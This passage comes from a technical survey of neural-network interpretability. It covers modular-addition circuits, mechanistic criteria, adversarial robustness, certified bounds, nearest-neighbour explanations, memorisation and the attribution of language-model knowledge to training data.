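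In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the detailed difference as well. They examined hundreds of trained networks, including a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to that network's first layer of units after attention formed a filled disc, as the midpoints of a pizza network do, and more than 99% of their variation lay in two dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They did find a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding them together first. These networks keep a separate circle for each number, which gives a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). They argue that this is still the same family of solutions, because flattening the torus in a certain way gives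 the disc.

If they are right, the clock and pizza networks are weaker evidence that networks learn different algorithms from the same data. The comparison of the lists doesn't depend on this, because it needs only two possible ways of getting the same answers. The dispute also gives some idea of what evidence about mechanism looks like, since the participants all agree on the training examples and argue about weights, internal representations and how the outputs vary with the inputs.

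### The same data, different circuits

A network's mechanism can change during training even though the data stays the same. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised its training sums over about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the circuit that adds angles, while its loss on the training sums stayed flat. Inspecting those sums would not have revealed this change, because the questions and their correct answers stayed the same.

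Separate training runs can also produce different solutions. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on sums modulo 59. Only 34% met a strict test for placing the numbers on circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze in detail.

These comparisons changed several things at once, such as the network's design and its starting weights. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, ran a better-controlled experiment on sums modulo 31. They trained pairs of networks with the same training sums, starting weights and optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). The networks in each pair differed only in the gradients for the first hidden layer, which had 256 neurons. They trained one network with the usual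 gradients and the other with gradients rescaled so that every neuron's gradient had the same length but kept its direction.

To measure how widely each network spread its computation, they used the lengths of the neurons' outgoing weights. If $a_j$ is the length for neuron $j$, the effective number of neurons is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of the same length, and 1 if only one neuron has any. Ordinary training produced about 154 effective neurons, and training with equal gradients about 254. The difference arose because weight decay constantly shrinks the weights, and some neurons' gradients were too small to offset this. In the ordinary networks, about 84 neurons ended up nearly unused.

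| Measure | Ordinary gradients | Equal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Accuracy on new sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons deleted, most harmful first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons deleted, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes through the data needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

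The networks therefore differ in ways that would matter to an engineer. The spread-out circuit keeps working after more neurons fail, when the most important ones fail first. The concentrated one is easier to shrink and learns subtraction faster, largely because its nearly unused neurons are available for the new task.

Sager and colleagues also took ordinary networks that had already learned to add and continued training them on the same sums with equal gradients. Within 300 passes, the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to more than 240, while accuracy on new sums stayed above 98%.

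They report that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, which adds angles at several frequencies and is not the pizza algorithm. They fitted each network's output scores with a formula made of terms like the clock score, and this formula alone gave the right answer to every new sum. But it explained only 57% of the variation in the ordinary network's scores and 42% in the other's. The two networks share a method at the level of the clock formulas, but much of what they compute is still unexplained.

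In this experiment, Sager and colleagues kept the training data and the starting weights the same and got different circuits, so the data do not determine the circuit, even together with the starting weights. A complete copy of the training data therefore can't show which circuit a network has, and neither can a few examples from it, unless they come with information about the network or its training.

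Attribution scores would probably differ between the two networks, because the scores depend on gradients, which the experimenters changed. The networks still appear to share an algorithm, so a difference in scores wouldn't imply a difference in algorithm. Nor do identical scores guarantee the same computation, as the models that detect ears or sofas showed. A developer who wanted to know how many neurons could fail before the network broke down would have to examine or delete neurons.

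### What counts as mechanistic

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs internally. They set two criteria for an analysis to count as mechanistic:

- It must deal with the network's internals, such as representations, single neurons or learned weights, and not only with the relation between inputs and outputs.
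- It must make causal claims and support them by interventions, such as removing or replacing a component, because a correlation is not enough.

The second criterion excludes many analyses that look inside the network. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier to read from a network's representation whether a sentence is about the past. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues accept such a result as mechanistic only if someone then changes that part of the representation and tests how the network's behaviour changes. By this standard, the disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found is a description of the network's internals, and showing that the network relies on it would take a further experiment.

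Barez and colleagues write that training data attribution does not meet the two criteria. Many of its methods use gradients or search for matching text, without examining intermediate representations. These methods attribute a behaviour entirely to the training data and leave out the computation between the data and the behaviour.

This seems slightly too harsh on methods that use gradients, since a gradient with respect to the weights depends on the network's internals. But the usual attribution score doesn't show which components were involved. Attribution can also only support causal claims about what would have happened with different training data, whereas a mechanistic claim is about what the trained network does with an input. Barez and colleagues still include attribution in their survey because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis.

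### Testing a claim by intervention

Testing an attribution score means changing the data weights $w$ in the earlier expression $f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w))$ and training again, which produces a different network. To test a claim about mechanism, a researcher keeps the finished network and changes something inside $\phi$, its computation for one input. The researcher has to use the claim to predict the effect of that change, and should choose a prediction that would probably fail if the claim were false.

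Nanda and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on their claim that their network adds numbers using five frequencies and that its last step computes the answer from ten directions in the hidden layer, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. If so, removing those directions should ruin the network's performance, while removing everything else should do little harm. The table gives the loss after each change. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

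| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas | 0.00000025 |

The network did slightly better with only the parts in the explanation, but without them it did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. In the last test in the table, Nanda and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change, so the formulas captured nearly everything those neurons contributed.

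These results are strong evidence that the network uses the five frequencies, but they don't show that it uses the clock algorithm. A network that uses the pizza algorithm also relies on a few frequencies, so removing them would damage its performance too. To tell the two algorithms apart, an experimenter needs an intervention that would affect them differently.

Zhong and colleagues told the two kinds of network apart by restricting each network to a single circle. With one circle, a pizza network should fail when the two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite each other, like 8 and 2 on a clock face, while the gap between the numbers should not affect a clock network. As predicted, the accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to zero at particular gaps, and the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the gap. The pizza formula also explained about 99%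 of the variation in the scores of the fixed-attention network when it was restricted to one circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

The result for ordinary attention is hard to reconcile with the disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in a network with ordinary attention, unless the network's later steps remove the effect of the gap. Yip and colleagues' work suggests that this kind of correction is possible. Their pizza networks used extra frequencies to make up for a small pizza factor, which made their output scores look more like a clock's. An intervention that restricts the circles and records the effect at each later step could help settle the question.

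## What examples reveal about small changes to the input

To test a claim about mechanism, researchers change something inside the network. To test robustness, they leave the network alone and change the input. The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's output. If $F(x)$ is the label that the network gives to $x$, then

$$r(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)\}$$

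where $\delta$ is the change and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is its size. A photograph of a cat has a large radius if it would have to change a lot before the network stopped answering "cat". This depends on where the network's decision boundary lies, which the training examples usually leave open.

### The same neighbour, different radii

Suppose each input is a single number and the two training examples are 0, labeled "dog", and 1, labeled "cat". One network has its boundary at 0.5 and another has it at 0.89. Both fit the data perfectly and label a new input of 0.9 "cat".

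| Boundary | Label for 0.9 | Nearest neighbour | Distance to neighbour | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cat | 1 (cat) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.89 | cat | 1 (cat) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A user would get the same explanation from both networks, although one prediction is 40 times as secure as the other, which is the weakness Dodge pointed out. The example at 0 does show that the radius can't be more than 0.9, because both networks label it "dog". Any training example that the network labels differently from the input sets a maximum in this way. But to know whether a prediction is secure, a user needs a minimum, and the examples don't supply one.

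A sum over training examples that exactly equals the network's output at an input of 0.9 also gives no information about the output at 0.88.

Classifiers trained on the same real data can also have very different boundaries, according to Ross (2018) in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*. To find them, Ross trained a classifier, identified the parts of each input to which it was most sensitive, and trained another classifier with a penalty for sensitivity to those parts. Repeating this produced classifiers with similar accuracy but qualitatively different boundaries.

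### When the examples do fix the boundary

The training examples settle the matter if the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier would put the boundary in the table at 0.5, halfway between the two examples. More generally, take a training example $p$ with the predicted label and another, $q$, with a different label. The distance from an input $x$ to the boundary between them is

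$$\frac{\lVert x-q\rVert^2 - \lVert x-p\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert p-q\rVert}$$

For the input 0.9, this is $(0.81 - 0.01)/2 = 0.4$.

With many training examples, it is harder to calculate the radius, which is the size of the smallest change that moves the input into another class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) shows that this change can be much smaller than the one needed when moving straight towards a training example from another class. Suppose training examples $p$ and $q$, from different classes, are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the input is at (10, 0.1). The input crosses the boundary after a distance of about 0.91 if it moves straight towards $q$, but after 0.1 if it moves straight down. Finding the radius means checking the distance to every region where a training example from another class is the nearest one. This can take a lot of computation, but it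 needs only the examples.

*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) shows that if examples from different classes are always at least $d_0$ apart, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives every training example the same label after any change smaller than $d_0/2$. Many modern classifiers don't have this property, and a tiny change to one of their own training images can alter the output. When the input is such an image, its nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero and with the correct label, so the user learns nothing from the neighbour about how secure the prediction is.

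### Features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces many of these errors to patterns in the data that help predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. With two classes, written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change:

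$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

To find out how much non-robust features contribute, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, chose the label "cat", and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. The picture still looked like a dog, but they labelled it "cat" in the new training set. In one version they chose each new label at random. In another they gave every class a fixed replacement, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal photographs with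 correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing. With random labels, the alteration might leave faint traces of the new class's visible features, which could account for a little of the accuracy. With fixed labels, the visible features indicate the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing.

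Suppose a network correctly labels a normal photograph "cat", and a program retrieves similar training examples with that label. If all the dogs in the training set were relabeled "cat", every retrieved picture would look like a dog. The list could perfectly reflect which pictures the network treats as similar, but the user would think it was broken.

It is harder to tell what an ordinary network relies on, because its retrieved pictures do show cats. The user notices ears and whiskers and concludes that they determined the network's answer, when the network may also have relied on faint patterns in the same pixels that a person can't pick out. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They propose changing what networks learn. When they built a training set from only the features that a robust network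 used, ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network.

Researchers disagree about how alien these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small patterns that look meaningless alone but are tied to recognisable ones. Some evidence also suggests that people can partly detect them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a machine would give an adversarial image, and did better than chance on most of the images. That task is easier than noticing an unknown pattern in a row of normal cat photographs without a list of answers to choose from.

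### Small changes that replace the examples

A small change to the input can also leave the predicted label the same but change which training examples are given to explain it. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) trained the last layer of an image network on 1,000 pictures to tell roses from sunflowers, then used influence functions to explain its predictions for 200 test pictures.

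In the influence formula, the test picture affects only one factor, the gradient of its own loss. Ghorbani and colleagues used this gradient to calculate pixel changes, too small for a person to notice, that would lower the scores of the three most influential training pictures. On average, only two of the five most influential pictures stayed in the top five, and the scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. For one picture of a sunflower, the top examples were originally sunflowers and yellow petals. After the change they were pink and red roses, although the network's confidence that the picture showed a sunflower had increased. Random changes of a similar size had much less effect, lowering the rank correlation to about 0.8.

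Here the network stays the same and only the picture changes, so this problem differs from the instability of influence estimates across training settings. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show that the explanation methods are broken. A method can correctly describe the network at both pictures and still produce very different explanations, because the network responds so differently to them.

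An unstable list of influential training examples is not a reliable sign of an unstable prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction of change that most affects the influence scores can be at right angles to the one that most affects the prediction. The list could therefore change completely when the label was not close to changing, or stay much the same until just before the label changed.

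### Confidence far from the data

A network can also be very confident about inputs that resemble none of its training examples. Bell and colleagues tested the small network they had trained on three clusters of points. They kept its exact path kernel and refitted the weight given to each training example. The resulting predictions were highly confident in regions far from every training point. The uncertainty they estimated from the kernel fell with distance from the data in most directions.

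The one-weight model shows how this can happen, because its kernel, $xx'$, grows with $x$. After one training step, the two training points contribute 0.09 and 0.36 to the output at 0.9, and 9 and 36 to the output at 90. The contributions are a hundred times as large at 90, even though 90 is much less like either point, so a large contribution doesn't mean that a training example is close or relevant.

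If the decision boundary is far from an input, the input has a large robust radius, so small changes won't alter its label. This can happen even when nothing in the training data gives a reason to believe the label.

### Neighbours as a warning

Neighbours can be good at detecting this lack of support. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for them at every layer of a network and check whether their labels agree. For a new input, the method works as follows:

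1. Run the input through the network and record its representation at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training examples with the closest representations.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for several hundred labelled examples that the network did not train on.

The method predicts the label with the most support and counts the neighbours that have a different label. The prediction's credibility is the share of held-out examples whose counts are at least as high. Suppose an input has 300 neighbours across a network's four layers, and 290 of them are labelled "cat". The count against "cat" is 10. If 600 of 750 held-out examples have a count of 10 or more, the credibility is 80%. If only 120 of the neighbours were cats, the count would be 180. Perhaps 15 held-out examples would have a count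 that high, for a credibility of 2%.

Papernot and McDaniel compared credibility with the probability that the network gives its own answer. They used inputs that the network had no basis for classifying and inputs rotated by 45 degrees.

| Network | Unusual input | Network's own probability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads handwritten digits | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| Reads handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
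| Reads house numbers | Photographs of objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
| Reads house numbers | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. This is a success for example-based explanation, and it comes from information that a short list of neighbours would leave out: how much the neighbours disagree, at which layers, and whether that disagreement is unusual.

Neighbours can also help researchers choose which change to an input to try. An image network had given the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, and earlier researchers had presented this as a case of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest neighbours with that label, which showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. They suspected that the ball mattered, so they cropped it out of the photograph,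 and the label changed to "racket". The neighbours alone could not have shown that the ball mattered, because they also shared skin colour, arm positions and clothing with the photograph. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that the cropping doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour.

They also hoped the method would resist adversarial examples, since an attacker would have to mislead every layer. In their tests it recovered many correct labels. Accuracy on altered traffic signs rose from 3.0% to 74.5% for one kind of alteration, but only from 6.5% to 13.6% for another.

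Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, later found that small changes designed to target the method could defeat it, and that credibility scores could not detect these changes without markedly reducing accuracy on normal images. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, measured the method's accuracy at 91.78% on small normal photographs and 0.06% on adversarial ones, no better than the network without the neighbours.

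The neighbours fail along with the network because they depend on its representations. If a small change to a picture of a cat moves its representation close to those of dogs, its neighbours will be dogs. Wang and colleagues found that this problem was much worse in deeper layers. They raised accuracy on altered photographs to 50.48% by training the network on adversarial examples and adding such examples to the pool of possible neighbours, but accuracy on normal photographs fell to 78.44%.

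### Searching for failures

The direct way to learn about an input's robust radius is to search for a small change that alters the output. A common method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats, keeping the total change within a limit. If the label changes, the size of the change is an upper bound on the radius. In the example with a boundary at 0.89, if the search reached 0.88, the upper bound would be 0.02.

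Failing to find a small change that alters a prediction doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might find one. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, for example, looked much stronger before researchers designed searches specifically for it.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no change up to a given size alters the output. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, obtain one by limiting how fast the network's output can change. Suppose the sign of a score $f(x)$ decides between two labels, and the score never changes by more than $K$ times the distance that the input moves. The label is then safe within a radius of

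$$\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

The two boundaries in the first table could come from the scores $x - 0.5$ and $x - 0.89$, which both have $K = 1$. At $x = 0.9$, the formula gives the correct radii, 0.4 and 0.01. The formula uses the network's score and the score's rate of change, but no training examples.

Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a limit $K$ for a deep network, but this limit is often far too high. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, $K$ is 1,024, and the certified radius may be a tiny fraction of the true one. Hu and colleagues avoid this by building a network from layers that never increase distances, so $K$ is 1 however many layers there are. Their largest version has about 2 billion weights. The last column of the table gives the share of test images that the network labels correctly, with a proof that no change within the stated radius alters the label.

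| Images | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. An ImageNet picture typically consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of size 1, spread evenly, would alter each number by about 1/388, less than one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Achieving even these radii greatly reduces the network's accuracy.

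Randomised smoothing works with ordinary networks. A program adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, the answer is safe within

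$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The program estimates the probabilities from samples, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the network's answer for the original picture, much as the explanations of Su and colleagues apply to their wrapper. Accuracy tends to fall because ordinary networks handle noisy pictures badly, though Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, report improvements in both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a formula.

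Verification software tries to prove a stated property of a particular network. Many of these programs calculate the range of values each layer could produce for all the allowed inputs. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the program splits it into cases and tries again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which a program can prove the property, find a counterexample, or run out of time. A wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one earns.

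The competition has grown from eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' report on VNN-COMP 2025, to eleven in 2026, but many of its problems are still modest. One set uses transformers with two or three layers that classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly. Each pixel may change by one brightness level, and the competing team that proposed the set removed the easiest cases. Another set uses a network with 138 million weights, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so the label of an input very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

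All these guarantees cover only specified changes, usually small shifts in pixel values. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels by large amounts and fall outside the certified radius, even though a person would barely notice. A certified label can also be wrong, since even a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

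## What examples reveal about behaviour on new inputs

A certificate of robustness covers small changes to one input. But most inputs that a network receives after training aren't slightly altered copies of a known picture, and some are of a kind absent from its training data. To predict the network's response to them, a developer needs to know how it generalises. Training examples are good evidence about some new inputs, especially unusual ones that closely resemble a single training example.

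### Rare cases

Networks usually fit nearly all of their training pictures, including mislabelled ones and ones that look nothing like the rest of their class. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested an explanation Feldman had proposed a year earlier. Natural data contains many rare kinds of picture, some of which may have only one training example. Unless the network memorises that example's label, it will probably get other pictures of the same kind wrong. During training, the network can't distinguish these useful rare examples from mislabelled ones, so it memorises both.

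Their measure of memorisation is the difference that a training example makes to the network's accuracy on that same example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P\big[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ in training}\big] - P\big[h(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}\big]$$

Here $h$ is the trained network, $x_i$ is the picture, $y_i$ is its label, and the probabilities are over random training runs. If networks trained on an odd picture of a bee label it correctly 90% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, the score is 0.7. Replacing $x_i$ and $y_i$ with a test picture and its label gives the influence of training picture $i$ on that test picture.

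Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, instead of leaving out one picture at a time. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on any given picture and 1,200 were not, so comparing the two groups gives that picture's effect on every test picture at once. They then looked for pairs of one training picture and one test picture from the same class, where the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

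| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test pictures | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test pictures with only one such training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The two pictures in a pair usually look very similar. When the influence was above 0.4, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of these showed similar things but came from different sets of photographs.

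Feldman and Zhang then trained new networks without the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which made up at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, 2.38 of which came from those 888 pictures.

Example-based explanation probably works best when the network has memorised a training image. "The network recognised the bee in this photograph because it had learned from that one" is a causal claim, and retraining supports it. The explanation also helps with prediction, since a new photograph very like the memorised one will probably get the same label. That label may be wrong, because the pictures with the highest memorisation scores included some that were mislabelled.

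For 91% of the test pictures in CIFAR-100 and 97% in ImageNet, however, the search found no single memorised training picture that made much difference to the network's answer. A short list of examples would therefore leave out most of the reason for that answer.

The good cases also take a lot of computation to find. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer, which was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network. But it found 38 memorised training pictures in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 for the full method, and most of the pairs of training and test pictures it found had no visible similarity.

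### Stand-ins that match only on familiar data

When an input has no single obvious source in the training data, a developer might try to predict the network's behaviour with a simpler model built from that data, such as a vote among nearest neighbours. If the simpler model agrees with the network on ordinary test data, the developer might trust it on other data too. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such agreement holds on other data in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, though they used different kinds of simplified model.

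In one study, small transformers learned to complete strings of brackets, such as ([]{}), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. There were 20 types of bracket, and the training strings nested them at most ten deep. The trained networks seemed to use a method much like one a human programmer might choose. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second attends to the latest unmatched bracket at the current depth.

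To decide where to look, the second layer compares lists of numbers for different positions. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most, across 1,000 training strings.
- They sorted the lists from those strings into clusters and replaced every list with the nearest cluster centre.
- They made the layer look only at the position with the highest score, when the original spreads its attention over several.

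With four directions, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The clustered version also matched the original less closely on these patterns. The third version matched the original everywhere except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original got about 75% right and the third version did slightly better.

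A stand-in can make a network look better or worse at generalising than it is. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

None of these stand-ins was a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the results apply to example-based explanation only by analogy. The closest analogue is the clustered version, which treats each new list of numbers as if it were a typical one from training. A neighbour vote could diverge from its network on unfamiliar data for the same reason, but this would need its own test. The results also give researchers who study mechanism reason for caution, because these researchers often simplify a network's representations in the first of these ways before interpreting them.

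### Tracing a language model's answers

Most of the research on sources and generalisation concerns language models, for which a new input is usually a sentence that appears nowhere in the training text. Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, they examined the top-ranked passages and found that the scores mainly followed surface features of the text, not its meaning. They also found that influential passages tended to share fewer words with the query in larger models, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

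Two papers from 2025 showed that influential text is often not what a reader would expect. Ruis and colleagues concluded that procedural knowledge in the training text drives a model's reasoning. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for factual questions in that study, text supporting the answer was among the 500 most influential documents in only 30% to 55% of cases. In the second paper, the conference version of the study by Chang and colleagues, keyword search was better than influence at finding sentences that state a fact, but worse at finding sentences that change the model's answer.

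A highly ranked passage that doesn't state the fact might be a real source of the answer, or the estimate that ranked it might be wrong. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which text the model learned from.

### Removing the source

Sindlinger and colleagues compared models trained with and without the relevant text. For grammar, they used up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and freely licensed text. For each of four patterns, they tested whether a model gave an acceptable sentence a higher probability than an unacceptable one, so guessing would be right half the time.

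For each test case that only the model trained on the full data got right (between 33 and 354 per pattern), they ranked a sample of five million training sentences by their influence on the acceptable sentence minus their influence on the unacceptable one. The table shows results for the largest models and for K-FAC, the most accurate of three influence methods on these patterns.

| Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, pattern removed | Top ten examples with the pattern |
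|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

Sentences like "The boy hurt himself" had the lowest score. But keyword search found this pattern every time, presumably because the two test sentences differ only in that one word. It did about as well as K-FAC on the "which" questions and worse on the other two patterns.

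The ranking also subtracted each example's influence on a matching wrong answer, which a user asking about a model's answer doesn't usually have. For "himself" and "anymore", ranking by influence on the acceptable sentence alone was much less accurate.

A model can often learn a fact that links two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, without training on any sentence that mentions both. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all such sentences from Wikipedia for a set of facts. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text, a model trained before the removal answered 659 correctly. A new model trained on the remaining text still answered 398 of those correctly, along with 158 that the first model had got wrong. These gains may have occurred because removing sentences about Warsaw, for example,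 makes a model less likely to answer "Warsaw" for the Czech Republic, so it could answer "Prague" instead.

For facts that only the full model knew, at most 35% of the top ten examples counted as containing the fact. For the Wikipedia model, the figure was at most 26%. With K-FAC, only 19% of the Wikipedia model's top examples mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a step in their calculation that gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

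### Are the other examples indirect evidence?

Sindlinger and colleagues argue that most of the grammatical examples without the target pattern are still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A sentence with "not" but without "anymore" might help with the second pattern in the table.

This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. They decided which partial matches to count after looking at the retrieved sentences. Words like "not" and "his" are common, so a random sample would contain some of the same matches. They also didn't retrain a model without the partial matches to see whether its answers changed.

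There is little evidence that the rankings reflect much beyond the wording of the test sentence. Of the retrieved sentences that contained a reflexive, 96% used the same one as the test sentence. For words like "anymore", the figure was 79%, even though sentences with "ever" or "yet" would also have counted.

Some of the errors probably come from the way researchers calculate influence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents stating it. As the number of documents stating a fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that one well-known method recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. Documents that imitated the wording of the question but contained no answer made the results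 worse. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the gradient that influence methods normally use. Once a model has learned a fact well, $p$ is close to 1 for the tokens that state it, so the factor $1-p$ almost removes them from the score. The factor is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, compared with 0.9 for an unpredictable token with $p = 0.1$. Because the usual score combines all the tokens in a document, the few that state the fact have little effect on the total.

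The fix was to drop the factor and average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised the share of correct documents recovered from 1% to 100%. Across methods and datasets, the gain ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

Sindlinger and colleagues used the standard loss, so better estimates might raise their figures too. But Yu and colleagues made sure that every answer came from a document stating it. In ordinary training, a model can also learn a fact or pattern from text that doesn't contain it, and a perfect method would have to rank that text highly.

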